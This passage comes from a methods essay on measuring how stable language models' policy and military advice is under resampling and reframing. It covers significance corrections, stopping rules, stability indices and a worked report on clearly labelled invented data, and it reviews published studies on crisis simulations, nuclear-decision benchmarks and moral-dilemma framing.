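The Bonferroni correction guards against this but requires more runs. Detecting a 10-point effect at a rate of 50% takes 385 runs per frame for a single test, about 730 for 20 tests and about 1,050 for 322 tests. The number of runs rises slowly because each further cut in the significance threshold raises the critical value only a little.

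The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections lose less power than Bonferroni. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04 and 0.30 (invented data). Bonferroni compares all five with 0.01 and keeps only the first. Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It keeps two and still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on, and keeps every result up to the largest p-value that passes. It keeps four because it uses a looser standard, controlling the expected share of false alarms among the findings.

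Lin recommends choosing a few main comparisons in advance and applying the Holm correction to them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a larger but limited set of exploratory tests. For open-ended exploration, researchers should report confidence intervals without claiming significance. A tester might therefore choose one main comparison, such as "prevents" against "lets happen" averaged over all scenarios, and treat results for single scenarios as exploratory. Lin also asks researchers to report every prompt they tried and abandoned, since dropping prompts that showed no effect amounts to running more tests without counting them.

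Elkins and Chun made 30 calls for each phrasing of each scenario and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They report 80% power for effects of 0.30 or more, close to the 73% that the formula above gives for a shift from 50% to 80%. They measure fragility by reversing the answers to negated phrasings, then subtracting the lowest agreement rate among the four phrasings from the highest. Noise biases this score upward. If a model endorsed an action half the time under every phrasing, its expected score with 30 calls per phrasing would be about 0.19. Elkins and Chun call a score below 0.2 robust, so many models with no framing effect on such a scenario would score too high to qualify. Noise alone can't explain the average score of 0.52.

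### When to stop sampling

Stopping at the first significant p-value raises the false-alarm rate. If the frame has no effect and the tester checks five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%. A tester who wants to be able to stop early can plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

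Another approach is to stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough. Lin's example is to sample until the 95% confidence interval for an average score is within ±0.2 on a five-point scale. For the licensing rule, an interval of ±5 points around the gap takes about 770 runs per frame when the "adopt" rate is near 50%. Stopping this way doesn't favor finding an effect, because it depends on the interval's width and not on whether the interval excludes zero.

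The rule can fail badly when the interval comes from the normal formula. If the first ten answers under each frame are all "adopt", the interval has zero width and the tester stops at once, although the true rates could still differ by 20 points. Using the Wilson interval or requiring a minimum number of runs avoids this.

### Estimating the numbers from a pilot

All these calculations need a guess at the variances, which a fixed rule such as "always run each prompt ten times" can't provide. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) illustrates this for questions that ask models to recommend brands. It reanalyses five studies by Żatuchin's own research group, and a company he runs, Rankfor.AI, uses the method in a commercial product. The first version recommended five to seven runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmation and 15 to 20 for rigorous studies. The corrected version withdraws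 those tiers because the analysis code had replaced the study data with synthetic data.

The corrected results depend heavily on what the tester wants to compare. In one study, three models answered 250 questions five times each. Żatuchin used the generalizability coefficient described earlier to measure how reliably the average number of brands per answer distinguished one combination of model and question from another. The coefficient was high, at 0.84 for one run and 0.96 for five, because different questions produced very different numbers of brands. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, the coefficient was only 0.27 with five runs of a Gemini model (95% interval 0 to 0.52).

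His replacement rule is to run a pilot of about ten calls per prompt, estimate the variance between prompts and the variance between repeats, and choose

runs per prompt = 4 × (variance between repeats) / (variance between prompts)

which gives a coefficient of 0.80. For the 250 questions, one run is enough. For the five gift questions, the estimate is 56, but the uncertainty runs from 19 to no finite number, since the data are compatible with no difference between the versions at all. In a framing test, the variance between wordings is often small and equally hard to pin down, so a pilot with four or five wordings can show that wording matters without showing how much.

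The method worked reasonably well on other teams' data. Żatuchin used the first ten runs in three public datasets to predict how reliable averages over more runs would be, and 37 of 39 predictions met the accuracy standard he had set in advance. One dataset contained 100 rounds of a political questionnaire given to ChatGPT, and ten rounds were enough to predict the reliability of an average over 50. None of the three datasets concerned brand recommendations.

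Detecting a difference between two conditions is a different task from distinguishing questions from one another. In Żatuchin's simulations, a standard rank test with five runs per condition detected a "large" effect only 15% to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs. He measures effects with Cliff's delta, the probability that a random answer from one group scores higher than one from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. For yes-or-no recommendations, this is the gap between the two "adopt" rates, so his "large" effect of 0.474 is a shift of 47 points. His "small" effect, about 15 points, needed more than the 40 runs per condition at which his simulations stopped. By the formula for two proportions, it needs about 178 per condition when the rates are near 50%.

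His gift data also show that using only a few wordings can limit a test. Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands for a husband or boyfriend and 12.9 for a wife or girlfriend, with 20 answers per group. A regression gave a p-value of 0.089. A test that shuffled the four recipients between the two groups gave 0.67, and with only two recipients per group, its p-value could not have been lower than one-third.

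### Reading probabilities in place of sampling

Some services return the probabilities of the candidate tokens along with the text. If the prompt makes the model answer immediately with a single word, one call gives the probability of "adopt", with no need to count answers. Miller recommends this where possible. In his example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of samples can cut it by more than two-thirds, a reduction that token probabilities achieve with one call per question.

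In the invented table, 20 wordings per frame with 50 calls each took 2,000 calls and gave a standard error of 0.038. Reading the probabilities for the same 40 prompts takes 40 calls and gives a standard error of 0.032. The tester can best use the saved budget to write and check more wordings.

The tester must add up the probabilities of every token that could begin the same verdict, such as "adopt" and "Adopt", and check that those tokens account for nearly all the probability. That check would catch cases like Hua and colleagues' template, where the reply starts with "I". The probabilities should also correspond to the temperature users get, and the tester should repeat some calls to allow for serving noise.

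For a model that reasons before answering, the probabilities from one run are not enough. If the service returns probabilities for the final answer, the tester can sample many complete answers and record the probability of "adopt" at the end of each instead of the verdict. In the first section's invented example, where half the answers lead to "adopt" with probability 90% and half with probability 30%, this lowers the variance per call from 0.24 to 0.09, so the tester needs fewer than half as many calls. The gain disappears if the reasoning already determines the verdict, because the final probability is then close to 0 or 1.

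Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of calls, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the chance that a model gets a true-or-false question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the variance between repeats disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and only adding questions can reduce the resulting error in the average score. Lowering the temperature can also bias the average. If the chances are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

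## What should a report on the stability of a recommendation contain?

Once the calls are finished, the tester must reduce the table of counts to a few numbers. Researchers have proposed many measures for this, and they can give very different impressions of the same answers. In the invented data below, a tester wrote four wordings of each frame for the licensing rule and collected 25 answers to each wording.

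| Wording (invented data) | Adopt | Reject | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| prevents 60 of 100 serious incidents | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| stops 60 of 100 serious incidents | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| averts 60 of 100 serious incidents | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| heads off 60 of 100 serious incidents | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| **"Prevents" frame, total** | **80** | **10** | **10** |
| 40 of 100 serious incidents still happen | 16 | 2 | 7 |
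| 40 of 100 serious incidents remain | 14 | 2 | 9 |
| does not prevent 40 of 100 serious incidents | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| lets 40 of 100 serious incidents happen | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| **"Lets happen" frame, total** | **50** | **10** | **40** |

### Eight measures of the same answers

| Measure | Calculation | Result (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate between frames | 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) | 55% |
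| Cross-frame minus same-frame disagreement | 55% − 46.25% | 8.75 points |
| Total variation distance | ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) | 0.30 |
| Entropy, as a share of its maximum | −Σ p ln p / ln 3 | 0.58 ("prevents"), 0.86 ("lets happen") |
| Chance-corrected agreement between repeats | 1 − 46.25 / 50.75 | 0.09 |
| Best-to-worst spread in "adopt" across wordings | 92% − 68%; 64% − 36% | 24 and 28 points |
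| Framing effect divided by wording noise | 30 points / 7 points | 4.3 |
| Generalizability coefficient, 25 repeats | 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.008) | 0.78 |

The flip rate of more than 50% overstates the frame's effect, because two answers to the same prompt already disagree 46% of the time. Subtracting that leaves 8.75 points. This difference is on the squared scale described earlier, so it corresponds to a shift of about 30 points, the size of the drop in "adopt". The difference doesn't show which way the advice moved. It also includes any wording noise, but that is small here, since answers to different wordings of one frame disagree 46.5% of the time, almost the same as repeated answers to the same prompt.

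Total variation distance is easier to read, since 0.30 means that 30% of the answers would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It does not show which options gained those answers. If the "lets happen" frame had produced 40 "reject" and 10 "uncertain", the distance would still be 0.30. Sampling noise also inflates the distance in small samples.

Entropy is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the three options are equally common. It measures only how mixed the answers are, so a frame that turned 80% "adopt" into 80% "reject" would leave it unchanged.

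Agreement between repeats is high whenever one answer dominates. A model that answers "adopt" 95% of the time agrees with itself in about 90% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between people who label the same items, corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the answers were assigned to the prompts at random, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. But alpha depends heavily on which other policies are in the test. In the licensing data, alpha across repeats is only 0.09, because all eight prompts concern the same rule and get fairly similar mixtures of answers. If the tester adds eight prompts about a ban on all AI research and the model rejects the ban every time, alpha for the 16 prompts rises to 0.60, although no answer about the licensing rule has changed.

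The best-to-worst spread grows with the number of wordings, as it does with Sclar and colleagues' prompt formats. If the "adopt" shares under the "lets happen" frame kept varying as much as they do here, the expected spread would be about 26 points with four wordings and 46 with 20. Sampling noise alone would produce a spread of about 20 points with four wordings, 25 repeats each and an "adopt" rate of 50%.

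A report that gives a ratio of effect to noise should say which noise it means, because the ratio is hard to interpret otherwise. The framing effect of 30 points is 4.3 times the standard deviation between wordings (about 7 points after removing sampling noise), but only 0.67 times the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no answer (45 points). It is also 3.7 times its own standard error, and this last ratio grows as the tester adds wordings. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect, since a two-point effect could produce a ratio of 10 in a model with almost no noise.

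The generalizability coefficient is the least suitable of the eight as a headline figure. In the table, it measures how well averages of 25 repeats distinguish the eight prompts, so it is high when the prompts get different advice. A low value, such as Żatuchin's for the five gift questions, may mean only that the advice barely differs between versions.

The coefficient also depends on what the tester holds fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that two raters' scores usually agree well when every pupil writes on the same essay topic, because differences between topics no longer count as error. Similarly, if a test uses a single wording of each frame, differences between wordings don't count as error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a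 judge model scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores, and points out that the resulting coefficient of 1.000 would be the same for a bad judge. Varying the phrasing of the scoring instructions gave a more informative coefficient, though it was imprecise because there were only three phrasings.

Even with many policies, the relative version of the reliability coefficient can miss a framing effect completely. It reflects only whether the measured items keep their order, so it would not fall if a frame lowered support for every policy by exactly 30 points. The absolute version also counts shifts that affect all items equally. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates both versions.

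### Reversals and moves into "uncertain"

None of the single numbers above shows whether an answer changed from "adopt" to "reject" or from "adopt" to "uncertain". The tester can separate these cases by sorting the pairs of differing answers by the type of change.

| Two answers come from (invented data) | One "adopt", one "reject" | One of the two is "uncertain" | All disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
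| The same prompt | 12.9% | 33.3% | 46.25% |
| Different frames | 13.0% | 42.0% | 55.0% |

Direct reversals are no more common between frames than between repeats. Nearly all of the extra disagreement between frames involves the "uncertain" option, as did 98% of the changes in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

How much a shift to "uncertain" matters depends on what the reader does with that answer. A legislator who responds by consulting more experts loses some time, but the frame has not persuaded them to oppose the rule. If the legislature drops any proposal without a clear recommendation, "uncertain" has the same result as "reject", and the frame lowers the rule's chance of passing from 80% to 50%. Direct reversals matter in both cases, because two people with the same facts would receive opposite advice.

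A report should give the shares of all three options so that readers can apply their own weights. Some testers may prefer to score "adopt" as 1, "uncertain" as 0.5 and "reject" as 0. The average then falls from 0.85 to 0.70, a shift of 15 points instead of 30. But that scale puts "uncertain" exactly halfway between the two verdicts, which is wrong for the legislature that drops uncertain proposals.

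### Published indices

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured sensitivity to prompts separately for each question. They gave a model 12 versions of each question and compared every pair of versions, scoring 1 if one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0 otherwise. The PromptSensiScore is the average of these scores over the 66 pairs, and then over all questions. One wrong answer out of 12 gives a question a score of 11/66, or 0.17, and three wrong answers give 27/66, or 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues generally call a model robust if its average is below 0.1.

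This score detects changes that cancel out in average accuracy, but a model can also score well by failing consistently. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-70B had a score of 0.07 and solved 71% of the problems. GPT-4o solved 80% but had a worse score of 0.15, partly because it solved some hard problems under only some prompts, while Llama tended to fail them under every prompt.

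For questions without a right answer, the index uses a judge model's rating of each response, from 0 to 1. That makes it a poor measure of stability in policy advice, because two equally well-argued memos, one recommending "adopt" and the other "reject", would get the same rating and so a sensitivity of zero. If a tester compared the recommendations themselves, the index would be the flip rate between wordings, about 0.47 in the licensing data. Since the index has no baseline of repeats, readers could not tell that nearly all of this is sampling noise.

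In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) propose measures that come closer to what a framing test needs. They asked four models to sort texts into categories, with 30 rewordings of each instruction. Sensitivity, one of these measures, is the entropy of a model's answers for a text across the rewordings, divided by the maximum possible entropy. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, which makes it useful for finding weak points in a prompt. The ten most sensitive questions in one dataset were all about dates, and Llama-3-70B categorized them correctly only 51% of the time. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates count as numbers, this rose to 86%.

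Errica and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so most of the variation came from the rewordings. At temperature 1, sensitivity also includes sampling noise. The "prevents" answers in the licensing data have a sensitivity of 0.58, of which 0.56 is the average entropy of the answers to a single wording and only 0.02 comes from differences between wordings. This seriously limits the measure's use for reasoning models that do not accept a temperature setting.

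Their other measure, consistency, is 1 minus the total variation distance between the answer distributions of two texts that belong in the same category, averaged over pairs. A useless model can have a consistency near 1, either by answering at random, which gives every text about the same answer distribution, or by always giving the same answer. Errica and colleagues therefore recommend reading consistency together with sensitivity. A tester can adapt consistency to framing by comparing two frames of one scenario, since both should get the same advice. The licensing data then have a consistency of 0.70.

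In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024) calculated Krippendorff's alpha separately for repeats of one prompt and for paraphrases of it. They used 12 labelling tasks, such as judging whether a senator's post is populist, and repeated each original prompt 30 times. Most tasks had high agreement between repeats, but on several of them agreement fell below 0.8 or fluctuated even with fairly close paraphrases.

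| Index | What it compares | Needs right answers? | Separates repeats from wordings? | Value for a stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSensiScore (Zhuo and colleagues) | Correctness or quality under pairs of wordings | Yes, or a judge's ratings | No | Near 0 |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | Entropy of answers pooled over wordings | No | No | Near 0 |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Answer distributions of items in the same category | Yes, the categories | No | Near 1 |
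| Prompt Stability Score (Barrie and colleagues) | Labels across repeats, and separately across wordings | No | Yes | Near 1 |

PromptSensiScore and the Prompt Stability Score are both abbreviated PSS, but a high value is bad in the first and good in the second. A report that uses either should give the full name.

Barrie and colleagues' score is the best template of the four for a framing report because it separates the two kinds of noise. But its alpha depends on the mix of items, so the plain disagreement rates are easier to interpret when a test covers only one policy.

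### Standard errors or confidence intervals?

A single estimate needs some indication of its precision, but readers often misread the usual one, the standard error. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, notes that a bar extending one standard error each way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, while readers assume it almost certainly does. He found that AI companies mostly plot standard errors, often without saying so. The only report he found with 95% confidence intervals as error bars was from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

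Standard errors are still worth stating in the text, as Arawjo agrees, because other researchers need them to combine results. But turning them into intervals takes care when a test has few wordings. In the licensing data, the "adopt" share under the "prevents" frame is 80%, with a standard error of 5.2 points calculated from the four wordings. The usual 1.96 standard errors would give an interval from 70% to 90%. With only four wordings, the correct multiplier is 3.18, which gives 64% to 96%. For the "lets happen" frame, the interval is 30% to 70%.

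Although these two intervals overlap, the 95% interval for the difference between the frames runs from 10 to 50 points and excludes zero. Many readers would take the overlap to mean that the frames don't differ, but that test is too strict because the error in a difference is smaller than the sum of the errors in the two shares. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that just touch typically correspond to a p-value of about 0.006.

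*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), uses overlapping intervals to explain why a score of 87 out of 100 may be no better than 83. That reasoning is right for those scores but would miss the framing effect here, so a framing report should give an interval for the effect itself.

### A filled-in report

Official guidance on reporting AI tests covers most of what a framing test should disclose. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompts and all settings. It notes that the same model can behave differently when another company serves it. ISED adds the purpose of the test and any conflicts of interest.

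The Network's document covers tests of what models can do, not of how they tend to behave, so it doesn't mention noise baselines. It does warn that the way evaluators combine repeated answers affects what they measure. For example, reporting only the most common answer to each wording would hide the minority answers in the licensing data. All four "prevents" wordings would be reported as "adopt", and the other frame would have two "adopt", one "uncertain" and one tie.

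The baselines require repeated runs because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor" (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026). The following report is for the licensing rule, and every entry is invented.

| Item | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Does describing the rule by the incidents it lets happen, instead of those it prevents, change the recommendation? |
| Model and provider | Model X, version of 1 September 2026, through the developer's own service |
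| Date and order | 21 September 2026; calls alternated between frames; a control prompt gave similar answers at the start and end |
| Settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, medium reasoning effort, no other instructions |
| Sample | 1 scenario, 2 frames, 4 wordings per frame, 25 verdicts per wording |
| Refusals | 2 of 102 calls ("prevents") and 7 of 107 ("lets happen"); the tester replaced each with a new call |
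| Recommendation distribution, "prevents" | 80% adopt, 10% reject, 10% uncertain |
| Recommendation distribution, "lets happen" | 50% adopt, 10% reject, 40% uncertain |
| Framing effect (95% interval, allowing for the choice of wordings) | Adopt −30 points (−50 to −10); reject 0 (−7 to +7); uncertain +30 (+16 to +44) |
| Disagreement between repeats | 46.3% |
| Disagreement between wordings of one frame | 46.5% |
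| Disagreement between frames | 55.0%, including 13.0% direct reversals (12.9% between repeats) |
| Margin set in advance | 5 points in the "adopt" share; the whole interval lies beyond it |
| Prompts | All 8 published; none tried and dropped |
| Conflicts of interest | None; the developer did not pay for the test |
| Conclusion | The "lets happen" frame makes this model less likely to recommend this rule and more likely to say it is uncertain. The test does not cover other policies or models. |

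Refusals need their own row because a refusal gives no advice, while "uncertain" is one of the recommendations. Leaving refusals out of the percentages could also hide a framing effect if one frame caused many more refusals than the other. In this example, counting them as a fourth outcome lowers the "adopt" shares to 78% and 47%, so the effect is 32 points instead of 30.

Malformed answers can also distort a stability measure. When Barrie and colleagues removed them from a task that sorted survey responses by political issue, agreement rose sharply, so most of the apparent instability had come from the format. Removing them did little in another task, predicting votes from profiles without party or ideology, because the task itself was unstable. A tester who finds malformed answers should therefore report how many there were and give the results with and without them.

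## What have these tests found about strategic and policy advice?

Several countries are testing language models as aids to military decisions, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent the models' advice is. Their tests cover military crises, nuclear policy, moral dilemmas and political opinions. Most of the tests repeat each prompt, but few use more than one wording of a frame. Some also count a change in the facts as a change in framing.

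### How much strategic advice varies between repeats

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) tested five models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Chinese militia boats harass American warships and fire on a helicopter, and the model advises the president in one short paragraph. The newest models tested were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The researchers sampled 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.

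Earlier wargames had models choose from a list of actions, which made answers easy to count. The study compared free-text answers using BERTScore, which turns each word of two texts into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Less similar texts get a higher inconsistency score. The researchers tested the score on answers to ordinary questions and found that rewording a text without changing its meaning had little effect.

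Example pairs show what the scores mean. Two Claude answers with a score of 0.25 gave nearly the same advice, which was to express regret for the loss of life, propose talks and keep the ships in place. In a GPT-4o pair with a score of 0.65, one answer recommended pulling the fleet back and the other recommended holding its position. In a GPT-4o mini pair with a score of 0.72, one answer recommended sending more ships and the other recommended moving the fleet away from the conflict.

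All five models' answers varied enough to indicate differences in meaning. But the score averages similarity over whole texts, so it doesn't show how often the models would have given the president different advice. Sorting the answers into "withdraw", "hold" and "reinforce" would have given a recommendation distribution and a flip rate. The answers varied less when the prompt then described a new incident and asked for a response, which the researchers attribute to a smaller range of reasonable choices.

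Giving models fixed options avoids the problem of comparing texts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The scenarios covered crisis escalation, arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers ran every prompt five times at temperature 1, which produced 380,560 responses.

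All five runs gave the same answer on 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every prompt, all five runs would agree on about 44% of prompts. On 24% of the prompts, some runs chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use while others did not. Agreement was higher for arms control (65%) and nearly complete for building weapons (99%), where almost every answer was no.

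Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so these were not exact repeats. Shuffling stops a preference for one position from favoring the same option every time, but it adds order effects to the variation between runs. In the escalation scenarios, these effects were probably small, since models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time. In arms control, Llama chose the second of two options 65% of the time, so some of its disagreement between runs must come from the order. Running a sample of prompts with the options in a fixed order would separate order effects from sampling noise.

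### Framing shifts against that variation

Jensen and colleagues also added sentences to the escalation scenarios. One said the situation threatened the state's survival, and another raised either a strategic or a tactical nuclear strike as a possible response. With the strategic version, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The tactical version had a significant effect only on DeepSeek (5.4 points).

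The gap between prompt versions was small for DeepSeek compared with its variation between runs. On 42% of escalation prompts, its five runs mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers. When five runs split, either one differs from the other four or two differ from the other three, so 40% or 60% of the pairs disagree. Two DeepSeek runs of the same prompt therefore disagreed about nuclear weapons between 17% and 25% of the time. On the squared scale described earlier, a uniform shift of 8.3 points would raise that rate by 0.7 points. The rise would be larger if the sentences had strong effects in a few scenarios and weak ones elsewhere. A user who saw DeepSeek's advice change after adding the sentences would have little reason to attribute the change to them, although the average shift is real.

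The evidence for that average shift is good. Jensen and colleagues averaged the answers within each scenario, shuffled the version labels within scenarios to get p-values, and corrected for the number of tests. This rules out both sampling noise and differences between scenarios. But each added sentence had only one wording, so the design can't separate the effect of the frame from the effect of its wording. The sentence about survival also adds a new fact, which might justify different advice. The sentence about a strike is closer to a pure frame, because the list of options already included nuclear use. The two sentences always appeared together, so the results can't show which one moved the answers.

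Two prompts about a vote produced a much larger shift. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to choose between options A and B in a vote by all of humanity. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of the voters choose B. One prompt stated these rules from the voter's point of view. The other described what happens to each group, saying that those who chose B die if a majority chooses A, and everyone survives if a majority chooses B. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second. Excluding refusals and unusable answers, the shares were 4.5% and 76.5%.

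Wang and Zhang ran each prompt 20 times per model, and sampling noise can't produce a gap of 64.5 points across 82 models. The repeats give weaker support for conclusions about single families. The three DeepSeek models chose B in 25% of answers to one prompt and 35% to the other. The difference was not significant, and the paper calls the family "comparatively stable". But even if all 60 answers per prompt were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −6 to +26 points, so the test doesn't show that the family is stable. In the nuclear scenarios, the added sentences shifted DeepSeek's answers more than any other model's.

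Wang and Zhang used one wording of each frame, and the two prompts differ in more than viewpoint. The individual version states that a voter who chooses A will survive, but a reader of the group version has to infer it. A model could therefore choose B in the group version because it failed to infer that A is safe. Adding "anyone who chooses A survives" to both prompts would test this explanation. The explanation is consistent with the smaller shift among answers with visible reasoning. In those answers, the share choosing B rose from 0.3% with the individual prompt to 25% with the group prompt, compared with a rise from 5% to 81% in answers without visible reasoning. This comparison is exploratory because the answers with reasoning came from a different mix of models.

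The paper calls its models "independent agents" because no model could communicate with another, and it proposes that this isolation makes framing effects larger. No condition allowed communication, so the experiment can't test that idea.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation gives a cleaner pair of frames because the two differ by only one word. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), Elkins and Chun used 14 dilemmas, as in their other paper on phrasing, but tested 16 models. One dilemma concerns a repairman who can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. A model had to agree or disagree with one of two proposals, that he should rob the store or that he should not. Its judgment of the robbery shouldn't depend on which proposal it gets.

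The test counts agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. Adding "not" raised endorsement from 24% to 77% in four small open models and from 25% to 34% in commercial models from US companies, but lowered it from 37% to 21% in models from Chinese companies. Two other phrasings also mentioned the goal of the act, such as saving the daughter. Because these phrasings change more than one word, Elkins and Chun don't attribute their effects to negation.

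Elkins and Chun again measured fragility as the gap between the highest and lowest rates, but this time they corrected the index's upward bias. They simulated the index for models with no framing effect and subtracted the average. With 30 answers per phrasing, the correction lowered Gemini-3-Flash's index from 0.18 to 0.07, but that of Phi-4-mini, the most sensitive model, only from 0.86 to 0.81. Every model's index exceeded all 2,000 simulated values, so sampling noise can't explain the instability. However, each dilemma had only one wording of each phrasing, and the finding that financial questions were more fragile than medical ones is tentative because there were only two dilemmas per subject area.

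The counting rule was a bigger problem than the noise. Two people read 198 of the responses and coded what each one advised. Of the 102 responses that the rule counted as endorsements, 39 were not endorsements, and 25 of those 39 opposed the act. For example, a model might disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. The stated decision contradicted the reasoning in 13% of all coded responses and in 32% of those from small open models. This may be partly because the answer format required the decision before the reasoning.

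Across all the models, the human coders' results imply genuine endorsement rates of 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". The jump to 77% in the small models is therefore largely an artefact of the agree-or-disagree format. Their contradictory answers would still be a serious fault in an adviser.

A judge model could not replace the human coders. GPT-4o mini recognized clear support and clear opposition well but never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. A newer judge, GPT-5 mini, reduced the five categories to two. In the licensing example, where "uncertain" accounts for nearly all of the extra disagreement between frames, such a judge would hide most of the framing effect.

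### Temperature changes which noise a test sees

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured where the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, places eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The test converts agreement and disagreement into an economic and a social coordinate, each from −10 to +10. For every model, the researchers drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other prompt features. They read the probabilities of the four answers directly, so their estimates contain no sampling noise. They then split the variance into the spread of answers under one prompt, which a user would see as differences between repeats, and the differences between prompts.

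For the four largest models, the total variation changed little as the temperature went from 0 to 2. Most of it was between repeats of one prompt at high temperature, but more of it was between differently worded prompts as the temperature fell. Greedy decoding therefore replaced variation that repeats would reveal with variation that only rewording reveals, without making the models more stable. This shift was much larger in Qwen models than in Gemma models.

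This result makes it hard to compare framing effects from tests run at different temperatures. The nuclear benchmark ran at temperature 1, the dilemmas at 0.7 and the survival vote at 0.1. Wang and Zhang's models answered with a single letter, so the softmax formula shows how much a low temperature can matter. Suppose a frame moves a model's probability of choosing B from 45% to 55% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the same scores give 12% and 88%, so the shift grows from 10 points to 76. The 64.5-point gap in the survival vote may therefore be much smaller at the settings people normally use. Wang and Zhang also sent their calls through an intermediary service, and some of the models may not have applied the temperature setting.

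The negation study found the same pattern. Its index rose by 0.13 on the models that Elkins and Chun reran at temperature zero. They conclude that the instability is structural and that sampling had masked it. The comparison with simulated noise is better evidence that the instability is structural, because greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small shift.

The crisis simulation compared rewording directly with sampling. Its researchers wrote two equivalent alternatives for every line of the prompt, combined the lines at random into 20 reworded prompts, and took one greedy answer to each. An abstract of the study says that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling in most models, but the detailed results first reported are weaker. The rewordings caused about as much inconsistency as sampling one prompt at temperature 0.2, and significantly less than sampling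 it at 1. Changing the crisis, the model's role or the country it advised had a larger effect, comparable to sampling at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most models. Those changes alter the decision problem, so different advice may be right. Even the smaller result is hard to interpret because, as in Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the rewordings and the repeats ran at different temperatures.

Temperature can also change the average advice. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed an existing wargame in which a small Mistral model played eight nations over 14 simulated days. They ran ten simulations per setting and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. The average score per nation was 6.37 at temperature 1, 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01. This is probably because violent actions, which are rare but have very high scores,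 become even rarer at low temperature. Testing this model at temperature zero to remove noise would therefore make its advice look more peaceful than it is at temperature 1.

### Stable answers that carry no advice

Debevc and colleagues show that a questionnaire's format can make a model appear to hold a political position. A model that always picked the first option shown would score 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which counts as strongly authoritarian. Averaging over reversed labels and reversed options returns its score to the center. But a central score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is moderate. The smallest Gemma model stayed near the center whatever political role the researchers gave it, and its answers pointed in the expected direction 50% of the time, which is chance level.

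Telling a model to be a centrist had a different effect. In the largest Gemma model, the share of "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. The answers became less extreme but still mostly leaned left. A test of policy advice needs to report strength and direction separately, for the same reason that it should distinguish a move to "reject" from a move to "uncertain".

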